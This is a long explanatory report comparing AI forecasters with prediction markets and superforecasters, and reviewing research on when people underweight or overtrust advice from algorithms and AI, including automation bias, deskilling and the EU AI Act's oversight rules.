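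Two entries did beat the due-date price in tests without the correction. Cassi's system had an adjusted score of −0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters had −0.0173 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had already singled them out. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was leading on market questions, presumably based on many of the same forecasts used in this test.

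A forecast that closely matches the market price wasn't necessarily copied from it. One anonymous entry in the leaderboard's top 30 was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. But half of all market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, and a good independent forecaster would often give nearly the same number. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right."

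Some AI forecasters add information that market prices lack. Alur and colleagues found that their system was slightly less accurate than market prices, but that a combination of the two was more accurate than prices alone. A system that only copied prices could not have produced this improvement.

Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had drawn a favourable set of questions. Forecasters generally do best relative to the market when its price is near 50%, so a set with many such questions could make the superforecasters look better. Correcting for this barely changed their adjusted score, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

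The analysis also shows why the published index should not be compared across dates. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, though their forecasts had not changed. This happened because the institute calculates the index by adding the average difficulty of all market questions so far back to an adjusted score, and the newer questions were harder. The gap between two forecasters on the same day is more informative than either one's index, but that gap also shrinks as the questions get harder.

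### The Federal Reserve test

The *Financial Times* compared an AI forecaster, the market and superforecasters on interest rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. By Good Judgment's account, the newspaper tested the AI on decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to stop it from using later information. The AI did as well as the market but no better. According to its explanation for an April 2026 forecast, the AI had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and the newspaper concluded that the AI could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

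Superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average than futures prices in forecasting Federal Reserve rate decisions in 2024 and 2025, according to a *Financial Times* analysis cited in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was at one point below 90%.

That one success is weak evidence. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.006 if the event happens, and gets the worst possible score if it doesn't. The Fed normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so the comparison covers little more than a dozen. Fed decisions are also an unusually hard test of whether an AI adds anything, because traders with a lot of money at stake already study every one. Matching the market is a respectable result, but it is of little use to a treasurer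 who already watches futures prices.

### Who benefits from the claims

Good Judgment sells human forecasts to governments, charities and companies that might otherwise buy a cheaper AI forecast. FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen sell AI forecasts and gain when people believe that AI has caught up with human forecasters. Metaculus, which runs FutureEval, sells its Pros' forecasts. These interests are a reason to prefer public tournaments to a seller's own account of its record, though they don't make any seller's results wrong.

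Trading profits also need careful interpretation. The founder of an AI forecasting company told Astral Codex Ten that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Even if this is true, the system may not be more accurate than the best humans. As Astral Codex Ten points out, an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, while a person might need hours to find and analyse one. Founders whose systems lost money are also less likely to talk about it.

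### How good is "as good as a superforecaster"?

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gave ForecastBench's overall scores for October 2026. The third column below converts them back to Brier scores. The fourth describes an imaginary forecaster with the same score who is perfectly calibrated and equally confident on every question, for example always saying either 89% or 11%.

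| Forecaster | Brier Index | Brier score | Equivalent confidence | How often the likelier outcome fails to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 100 | 0 | 100% | never |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 | 89% | 1 time in 9 |
| Best specialized AI | 68.8 | 0.097 | 89% | 1 time in 9 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 | 83% | 1 time in 6 |
| General language models | just over 61 | about 0.15 | 81% | nearly 1 time in 5 |
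| Always 50% | 50 | 0.25 | 50% | 1 time in 2 |

Harford offers another equivalent for the superforecasters' score, a forecaster who gives 68.9% to everything that happens and 31.1% to everything that doesn't. That forecaster is always on the right side of 50% but never very sure. The two imaginary forecasters behave quite differently but get the same score, so a leader can't tell from the index alone which kind of error to expect.

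A forecaster who always says 50% is also easy to beat. In FutureEval's spring season, 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved as no. Someone who knew only that rate and gave every question a 33% chance of yes would have scored about 53 on the same index.

The superforecasters and the best AI systems are much more accurate than ordinary people, but both are still much closer to ordinary people than to perfect foresight. Their average scores include many questions that were nearly settled when they answered, so both will usually make larger errors than those scores suggest on the open questions that leaders are more likely to ask about.

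## Why do people reject or discount better forecasts?

On tournament questions, the best AI forecasters are more accurate than most people who might consult them, so most people would gain by moving their own estimates a long way towards the AI's. In experiments, people usually move less than halfway. Some of this reluctance is specific to machines, but people are also reluctant to follow advice from other people.

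### Advice from other people

In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 30 undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw another student's estimate for each event and could revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy. The advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised, so moving roughly halfway toward the advice would have been sensible. On average, the students moved only 27% of the way (a "weight of advice" of 0.27), and 28 of the 30 averaged less than half.

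*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people discount advice in favour of their own opinions, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. People noticed whether advice was good or poor, but discounted both kinds. Advisers also gained reputations quickly, and the results suggested that a good reputation is easier to lose than to win.

Discounting advice made Yaniv's students only slightly less accurate. Their average error fell from 56 years to 45 after they saw the advice. From the correct dates, Yaniv estimated that the best average weight on the advice was 0.44, which was 0.17 more than the students gave it. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have cut the remaining error by only 3 to 6%.

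The loss was small because giving an adviser too little weight does little harm when both people are equally accurate. It does more harm when the adviser is much better. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, moving halfway toward the adviser's estimate cuts the average squared error by 50%, and moving 27% of the way cuts it by 39%. If the adviser's typical error is instead half the size of the other person's, the best weight on the adviser's estimate is 0.8, which cuts the squared error by 80%, while a weight of 0.27 cuts it by only 45%.

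People also take too little account of how many opinions they are given. Yaniv (2012) reports that people who already hold an opinion give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If they treat AI forecasts the same way, a forecast that pools many runs may get no more weight than one from a single run.

### Why people favour their own estimates

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. A student who dates the Suez Canal to 1905 can recall why they chose that date. If the adviser says 1830, the student doesn't know what that estimate is based on.

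On this account, people who know more should discount advice more, because they can recall more support for their own view. As predicted, the more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, while the less accurate half gave it 0.33. In a second experiment, the more accurate half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice near their own estimate but 0.17 to advice far from it. The less accurate half showed no such decline. In a third experiment, advice that pointed towards the truth got more weight than advice that pointed away from it, perhaps because people could recall something in its favour.

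People may also discount advice because they overrate their own ability or feel committed to what they have already said. Yaniv doubts that a general self-serving bias would leave people so sensitive to how much they know. Commitment also seems an unlikely cause in these experiments, since the students answered privately, earned money for accuracy and never had to justify themselves. But it could easily add to the discounting when a minister has announced a forecast in public.

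If people discounted advice only because they didn't know the reasons behind it, giving them the reasons should help. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 400 South Korean employees a pension portfolio recommended by an AI, and also gave half of them a short rationale. The rationale made no detectable difference to how closely they followed the advice. This is only weak evidence against Yaniv's account, because a paragraph of general reasoning may not persuade people as much as reasons they have found themselves.

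Some discounting may also be sensible. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, points out that people in these experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but that trusting too much can do serious harm outside the laboratory. A real adviser may be trying to sell something. That risk is a good reason for caution about an unknown forecaster, but a weaker reason when the forecaster has a long public record on similar questions.

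### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people are harder on machines. In its first experiment, 361 participants played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read real students' application details and predicted each student's class rank as a percentile. A statistical model also predicted these percentiles from the same information.

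In one experiment, people who had seen a model's forecasting results were much less likely to choose the model over their own judgment than people who had not, even though the model was more accurate. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw their own results and the model's. Other groups saw only their own results, only the model's, or no results. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten further forecasts would depend on the model's accuracy or their own. The model's average error was 22 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants.

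Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's and the human's forecasting records, and the model had done better for 83% of them. This group was still among the least likely to bet on the model. Four experiments allowed a comparison between people who had seen the model outperform the human and people who had never seen the model perform. In three, seeing the model do better clearly made people less likely to choose it, and in the fourth the difference could have been chance.

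The participants judged the model's errors more harshly than their own. In the first experiment, confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people who had seen no results and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had seen the model's results were about as confident in its forecasts as in their own, and most people who felt that way chose their own.

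Unrealistic expectations probably played a part. In another experiment, people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Those with no experience of the task expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people got about 2. It was therefore reasonable for people to think less of the model after seeing it perform, but a mistake to choose human forecasts, which were even less accurate.

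The effect was not always large. Some participants in the airline experiment thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right. Most of these people bet on the model, whether they had seen it perform (55%) or not (63%).

Probability forecasts give people many chances to react this way. For the imaginary forecaster with the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the less likely outcome happens one time in nine. Over ten unrelated questions, there is a 69% chance that this happens at least once. A leader who drops the forecaster after the first apparent miss will probably do so within ten questions, even if every probability was right.

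### Letting people adjust the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people accept an imperfect model much more readily if they can change its forecasts a little. Participants predicted high school students' percentiles on a maths test, knowing that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They chose between using their own forecasts and using the model's under one of several rules.

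| Rule for people who chose the model | Share choosing it, laboratory (288 people) | Share choosing it, online (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 32% | 47% |
| Override 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| By up to 5 | not tested | 71% |
| By up to 2 | not tested | 68% |

How much people could adjust the model's forecasts had little effect on whether they chose to use it. Nearly as many chose it with a limit of two percentiles as with a limit of ten, even though the smaller limit keeps the final forecast almost identical to the model's. People who chose the model also adjusted its forecasts by less than they were allowed, on average by 5.0 percentiles with the limit of ten and 1.3 with the limit of two.

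This preference for control also applies to human forecasts. In a supplementary experiment, people were more willing to use another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people want a chance to correct any forecaster they expect to make mistakes.

Other remedies have had modest success. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found an average effect of 0.23, or 0.55 for changes to the setting where people encounter the algorithm. One promising method was telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful. This would presumably also make people more willing to use a bad algorithm, so it doesn't replace checking the algorithm's record.

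### When people prefer the algorithm

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw the same advice, 163 pounds. Half read that it was the average of other people's estimates, and half that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged people's estimates. The weight of advice was 0.30 with the human label and 0.45 with the algorithm label.

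People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to human advice when they forecast the chart positions of pop songs and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. In the attraction experiment, they gave the human advice about 0.12 less weight. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict that result, and on average the researchers expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

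These experiments control for quality because both groups saw the same numbers. But "an algorithm" is a vague description, so many participants may have imagined something more sophisticated than an average. The results show that people expect algorithms to be good at such tasks, but they don't show how people would treat a particular system after using it for a year.

In another experiment, Logg and colleagues compared lay people with 70 national security experts who make forecasts regularly. The experts relied less on the algorithm's advice than the lay people did, and this made them less accurate. The result fits Yaniv's finding that people who know more discount advice more, but it also shows that experts can discount advice too much. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 study in which people who knew more about the subject also relied less on a decision rule and performed worse.

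The same resistance seems to exist outside experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms to make clinical predictions, decades after Meehl's book.

### How both findings can be true

Logg's participants knew nothing about the algorithm's past performance, whereas Dietvorst's turned against the model after seeing its errors. Most of Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the errors chose the model. Dietvorst's 2015 paper is therefore evidence about how people react to an algorithm's mistakes, although other researchers often cite it as showing a general dislike of algorithms.

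How strongly people prefer an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In most of Logg's experiments, the alternative was advice from other people, while in most of Dietvorst's it was the participant's own forecast. Logg and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by giving 403 people Dietvorst's airline task, with no information about past performance. Participants' preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate than when it was another person's.

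People's views of their own ability can't fully explain why they reject better forecasts. In one of Dietvorst's experiments, 354 people chose between a model's forecasts and an earlier participant's, so their own ability was not at stake. Seeing the model's errors still made them less likely to choose it.

The experiments also measured different things. Dietvorst's participants had to rely entirely on one forecaster, while Logg's could move their estimates part of the way toward the advice. Someone who would give an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and another person's 0.30 appears to appreciate algorithms in Logg's design. The same person might well choose their own forecast if they had to pick between it and the algorithm's, and so appear averse to algorithms.

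Experience with a system doesn't always reduce reliance on it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems when they had read or seen that those systems were more accurate. Plausibly, people compare a system's performance with what they expected, so a system reputed to be nearly perfect could lose the most trust when it makes mistakes.

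### Has aversion to AI faded?

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies, with about 82,000 participants. It argues that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and don't think the task requires attention to an individual's circumstances. When both conditions held, people favoured AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations; otherwise, they favoured humans by 0.50. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person's response to AI would be more favourable than another's response to a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

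According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and to resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Most forecasts seem closer to fraud detection, because they concern things like bond yields, which have no personal circumstances to consider. But a chief executive who sees the company as a special case may want a forecaster who knows it well, and so discount an AI forecast even while accepting that the system is generally accurate.

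Effects vary widely around these averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives a range that should contain the true effect in 80% of new studies. Even where AI seems capable and the task impersonal, this range runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so some studies should still find mild aversion. The articles in the review date from 2000 to 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle et al., 2025) reviewed 440 results from about 76,000 people in consumer research. On average, people were slightly averse to AI (−0.21), but the effect was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. Responses were less negative in business and management than in areas such as transport and public safety.

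The reviews disagree about some details. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for software, while Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots. Both reviews include many studies of attitudes, which are an imperfect guide to behaviour. In Qin's review, people showed more appreciation for AI in what they said than in what they did.

### Is the problem AI, or advice?

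Experiments that measure the weight of advice are the most direct test because they show how far people move toward the advice, as well as whose advice they prefer. The last row of this table comes from *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*.

| Task | Weight on human advice | Weight on algorithm or AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of historical events (Yaniv) | 0.27 | not tested |
| Man's weight, average of many people (Logg) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
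| Man's weight, one other person (Logg) | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Song rankings (Logg) | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction (Logg) | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| City management forecasts | 0.44 | 0.38 and 0.41 |

None of the average weights on advice is above 0.5, whoever gave the advice. In the first of Logg's experiments, the man weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was almost perfect. People gave it 0.15 more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, but they still moved less than halfway from their own estimates to the advice. This pattern is older than modern AI. Yaniv describes a 1995 experiment in which people gave their own forecasts about twice the weight of a statistical forecast, which implies a weight of about 0.33 on the statistical forecast.

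In the most recent of these comparisons, the city management experiment, 69 people on a university course forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. They then saw a number labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. On average, they gave a weight of 0.38 to the city's system, 0.41 to the personal assistant and 0.44 to the human expert. When large gaps between a person's forecast and the number they saw count for more, the city's system comes first at 0.65 and the other two are at 0.55. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and everyone saw the sources in the same order with different tasks, so the experiment gives no good evidence of a preference for either humans or AI.

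Choi and colleagues ran a pension experiment with no human adviser, and people moved towards the advice by a similar amount. They randomly assigned people a cautious or an aggressive portfolio recommended by AI, and the two groups' final choices differed by 37% as much as the recommendations did. About a fifth of the participants changed nothing, and the rest generally moved about halfway to the recommendation.

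Some people never see the advice. In another part of the city management experiment, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's forecast. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Over ten such rounds, 20 of the 69 participants never saw it. The codes grew longer as the game went on, so boredom may have contributed to the decline. Some people also tried but typed too slowly. If staff ignore an AI forecaster, their organization should check how hard it is to use before concluding that they distrust it.

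The evidence that people distrust machines in particular is therefore mostly about how they react to errors. Human advisers can also lose a good reputation easily, but in Dietvorst's experiments people lost confidence in the model more consistently than in the human forecaster, even though the human's errors were larger. Before people see any errors, their general habit of discounting advice affects how much they use a forecast more than whether it comes from an AI does.

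People also adjust too little for the quality of the advice. Choi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Balakrishnan and others in which people combined their own forecasts with an algorithm's, and the weight they used depended only weakly on which forecast was more informative. Someone who gives every forecaster a weight of about 0.4 will give too little to an excellent one and too much to a poor one.

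## When do people trust AI advice too much?

People usually give advice too little weight, but in some settings they follow a machine's wrong advice even when they have better evidence in front of them. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying on an automated system's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other available evidence.

Trusting AI advice too much leads to two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss something because the system didn't flag it. Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI forecaster that monitors 200 suppliers and sends an alert whenever one looks likely to go bankrupt. A buyer makes an error of commission by dropping a healthy supplier after an alert that was based on the records of a failing company with the same name. If the buyer hears that another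 supplier has stopped paying its staff but does nothing because no alert came, that is an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no forecast to disagree with.

### From cockpits to clinics

Much of the early research was on pilots. In their 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse", and gave frequent false alarms as a common cause of disuse.

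Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). As Aviation Today (2000) describes it, 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator. Half had only the instruments, and half also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students with only the instruments. Students with the computer also followed wrong recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

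A related report, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, found that people performed modestly better with the computer aid on events where it made no error. Both groups faced the same events, so the report could also attribute the omissions to the aid rather than to general carelessness.

Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed the evidence on clinical decision aids in 2012 and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with having no aid. The increase was much smaller than in the flight simulator, perhaps because clinicians make many of the same mistakes unaided.

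Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a large effect in an experiment with 27 radiologists, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes. The radiologists rated on a standard scale how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and were shown ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten AI ratings were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

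| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of these cases right. The figures don't show how they would have rated the same mammograms without the suggestions. The suggestions also didn't come from a real AI product, and a hospital might have noticed and stopped using a product with that error rate, 12 in 40.

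### Wrong advice from language models

The most direct test with a language model is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional sources. Half got the model's real recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted the AI.

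Three physicians graded the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the whole difference came from the other three cases, the adjusted gap in overall scores on those cases would be about 28 points.

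The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap is automation bias. A physician might miss a diagnosis alone but get it right with ChatGPT's help. Giving that physician a bad recommendation instead of a good one lowers their score even if they ignore the bad one. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore come from missing out on good advice, and the rest from being misled by bad advice.

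Separate evidence suggests that bad advice does harm in itself. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. However, the AI in that study read medical images, and its errors were consistent.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had thirteen Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. This let the researchers separate following the AI from agreeing with it by coincidence. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion, and 38.8% if they couldn't.

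Most of the doctors who seemed to follow the AI's mistake would therefore have made it on their own. The remaining 17 points may be overreliance, but could also be chance (p = 0.09). The assistant improved the doctors' diagnoses overall, although at least one of the study's authors was affiliated with its maker. Similarly, when a director agrees with an AI forecast that turns out to be wrong, the organization can't tell whether the AI misled the director unless the director wrote down an estimate before seeing the AI's.

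Trials that plant wrong answers also miss omissions, the most common serious error in real medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on cases based on questions that generalist doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A list of recommended tests with one vital test missing looks much like a complete list. Following the AI's advice was still safer than doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

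### Forgetting to say "I don't know"

AI advice can also lead people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could consult a language model, which got these questions wrong almost every time.

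In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right and people without it got 27.5%. In one experiment, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, averaging 75.9 with AI and 29.6 without.

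It is normally hard to tell whether someone who follows AI advice is being careless or sensible. If a system is right 90% of the time and its user 30%, the user should answer more questions with its help, and a fall in "I don't know" answers is a good sign. Marcoccia and colleagues ruled out this explanation by choosing questions on which the advice was nearly always wrong. Following it could not improve accuracy, so the fall in "I don't know" answers in their study did not mean that the AI was helping.

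The participants, however, could not have known this in advance. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on three leading models, which all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right, so it is not foolish to expect a language model to know about films. The experiments show that people failed to notice bad advice, but not that they were wrong to expect good advice. They also don't show whether an AI that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers by as much.

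Putting money at stake helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They were right more often than other AI users, and consulted the AI less when doing so was optional. But in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, people with money at stake declined only 7% of the questions, compared with 39% for those without AI. Based on the averages, people with AI lost about 6.5 cents per question, while people without it lost less than 1 cent.

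Leaders can also be tempted to trust AI forecasts too much. An AI forecaster will give a probability for almost any question, including those where a careful analyst would say that nobody has a useful estimate.

### What makes overreliance worse

A heavy workload makes people worse at catching a machine's mistakes. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and two colleagues asked people to watch an automated engine monitor. Participants missed many of its failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel, but very few when monitoring was their only task. The busy participants missed more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

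Long runs of correct advice have a similar effect, which is why Dratsch's experiment began with ten correct suggestions. Someone checking a system that is right 99% of the time will find, on average, one mistake in a hundred answers, and may reasonably wonder whether checking is worth the effort. Users also get less practice catching errors as a system improves.

Fluent writing makes both right and wrong advice more persuasive. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs each. An AI classified ten of the photographs correctly and two incorrectly. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model.

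| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Answer with a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

On these figures, adding a written explanation to the AI's answer does more good than harm if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A good AI should easily exceed that, but a leader may not know whether it does on an unfamiliar kind of question. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found a less favourable balance in a randomized trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it.

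Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming a skin condition from a photograph. Wrong advice barely affected their accuracy, but they were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had few correct answers to lose. Medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people can treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

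Even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Xu and colleagues measured deference by the share of people who were right only on cases where the AI was right. When the AI's answer came with a written explanation, that share was 19 percentage points higher among physicians who saw the answer first. Average final accuracy was about the same in either order.

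People also defer more when advice is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Forecasts are an extreme case, because until the event happens or the deadline passes, a reader can check only the sources and the reasoning.

Some people are more likely than others to follow wrong AI advice. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, which they had secretly set to get some of the puzzles wrong. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that people who consulted it adopted its wrong answers more than 80% of the time. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less or scored lower on a test of reasoning ability were more likely to adopt them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that experts and people with more confidence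 in themselves follow wrong advice less often. But the security experts in Logg's experiments also rejected good advice, so confidence can also make people more likely to ignore advice they should take.

### Does relying on AI erode skill?

People can catch an AI's mistakes only if they can still do some of the work themselves. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025). It studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors were all highly experienced and still did some colonoscopies without the AI.

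Budzyń and colleagues compared these unassisted procedures in the three months before and after the AI was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, with no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same period. Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill. The doctors may have become less attentive on days without the AI, which might be easier to reverse.

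Students may fail to build a skill in the first place. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students retained less mathematical knowledge when they used generative AI, and contrasts this with calculators, which do the arithmetic but leave students to work out how to solve the problem. An analyst who always starts from an AI's probability might similarly never learn to find a base rate or judge how much news should change a forecast. Neither study involved forecasters. A decline in their skill would also be harder to spot, because measuring a forecaster's accuracy takes many resolved questions.

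### How one person can trust AI both too much and too little

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both how often people reject correct AI advice and how often they give up a correct answer when the AI is wrong. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered medical questions, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and could then revise their own. Physicians who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer 64.3% of the time, and those who were right kept their answer 64.6% of the time when the AI was wrong. They therefore made each mistake in a little over a third of the cases where they could have.

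These figures are pooled, so some physicians may have followed almost all of the advice and others almost none. Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. Relying on apparent support also made them miss good advice. When their own answer was wrong and no source seemed to support the AI's right one, they adopted it only 34% of the time.

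Whether people form their own estimate before seeing the advice probably explains much of the contrast with the previous section. Most experiments on advice-taking make people commit to an estimate first, so they have their own reasons to weigh against the advice. In the film and puzzle experiments, people could look at the AI's answer before they had one of their own. A manager might therefore discount an AI's forecast about their own industry, where they already have a view, but accept its forecast of a foreign election without question.

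People can also go from trusting a forecaster too much to trusting it too little. A manager who follows a forecaster closely through a long run of successes may abandon it after one conspicuous miss, even though its accuracy has not changed. Dietvorst's participants similarly tended to abandon a model they had seen make mistakes.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to act on.

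The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A forecast of whether a person will repay a loan can fall under Article 14, whereas a forecast of bond yields generally does not. The high-risk rules were mostly due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

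Critics object that awareness alone doesn't cure automation bias. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had just completed 20 hours of training in AI and how to evaluate it, yet flawed advice was still associated with much lower scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent work arguing that having a clinician present is not enough unless they have the knowledge, mental space, authority and opportunity to intervene.

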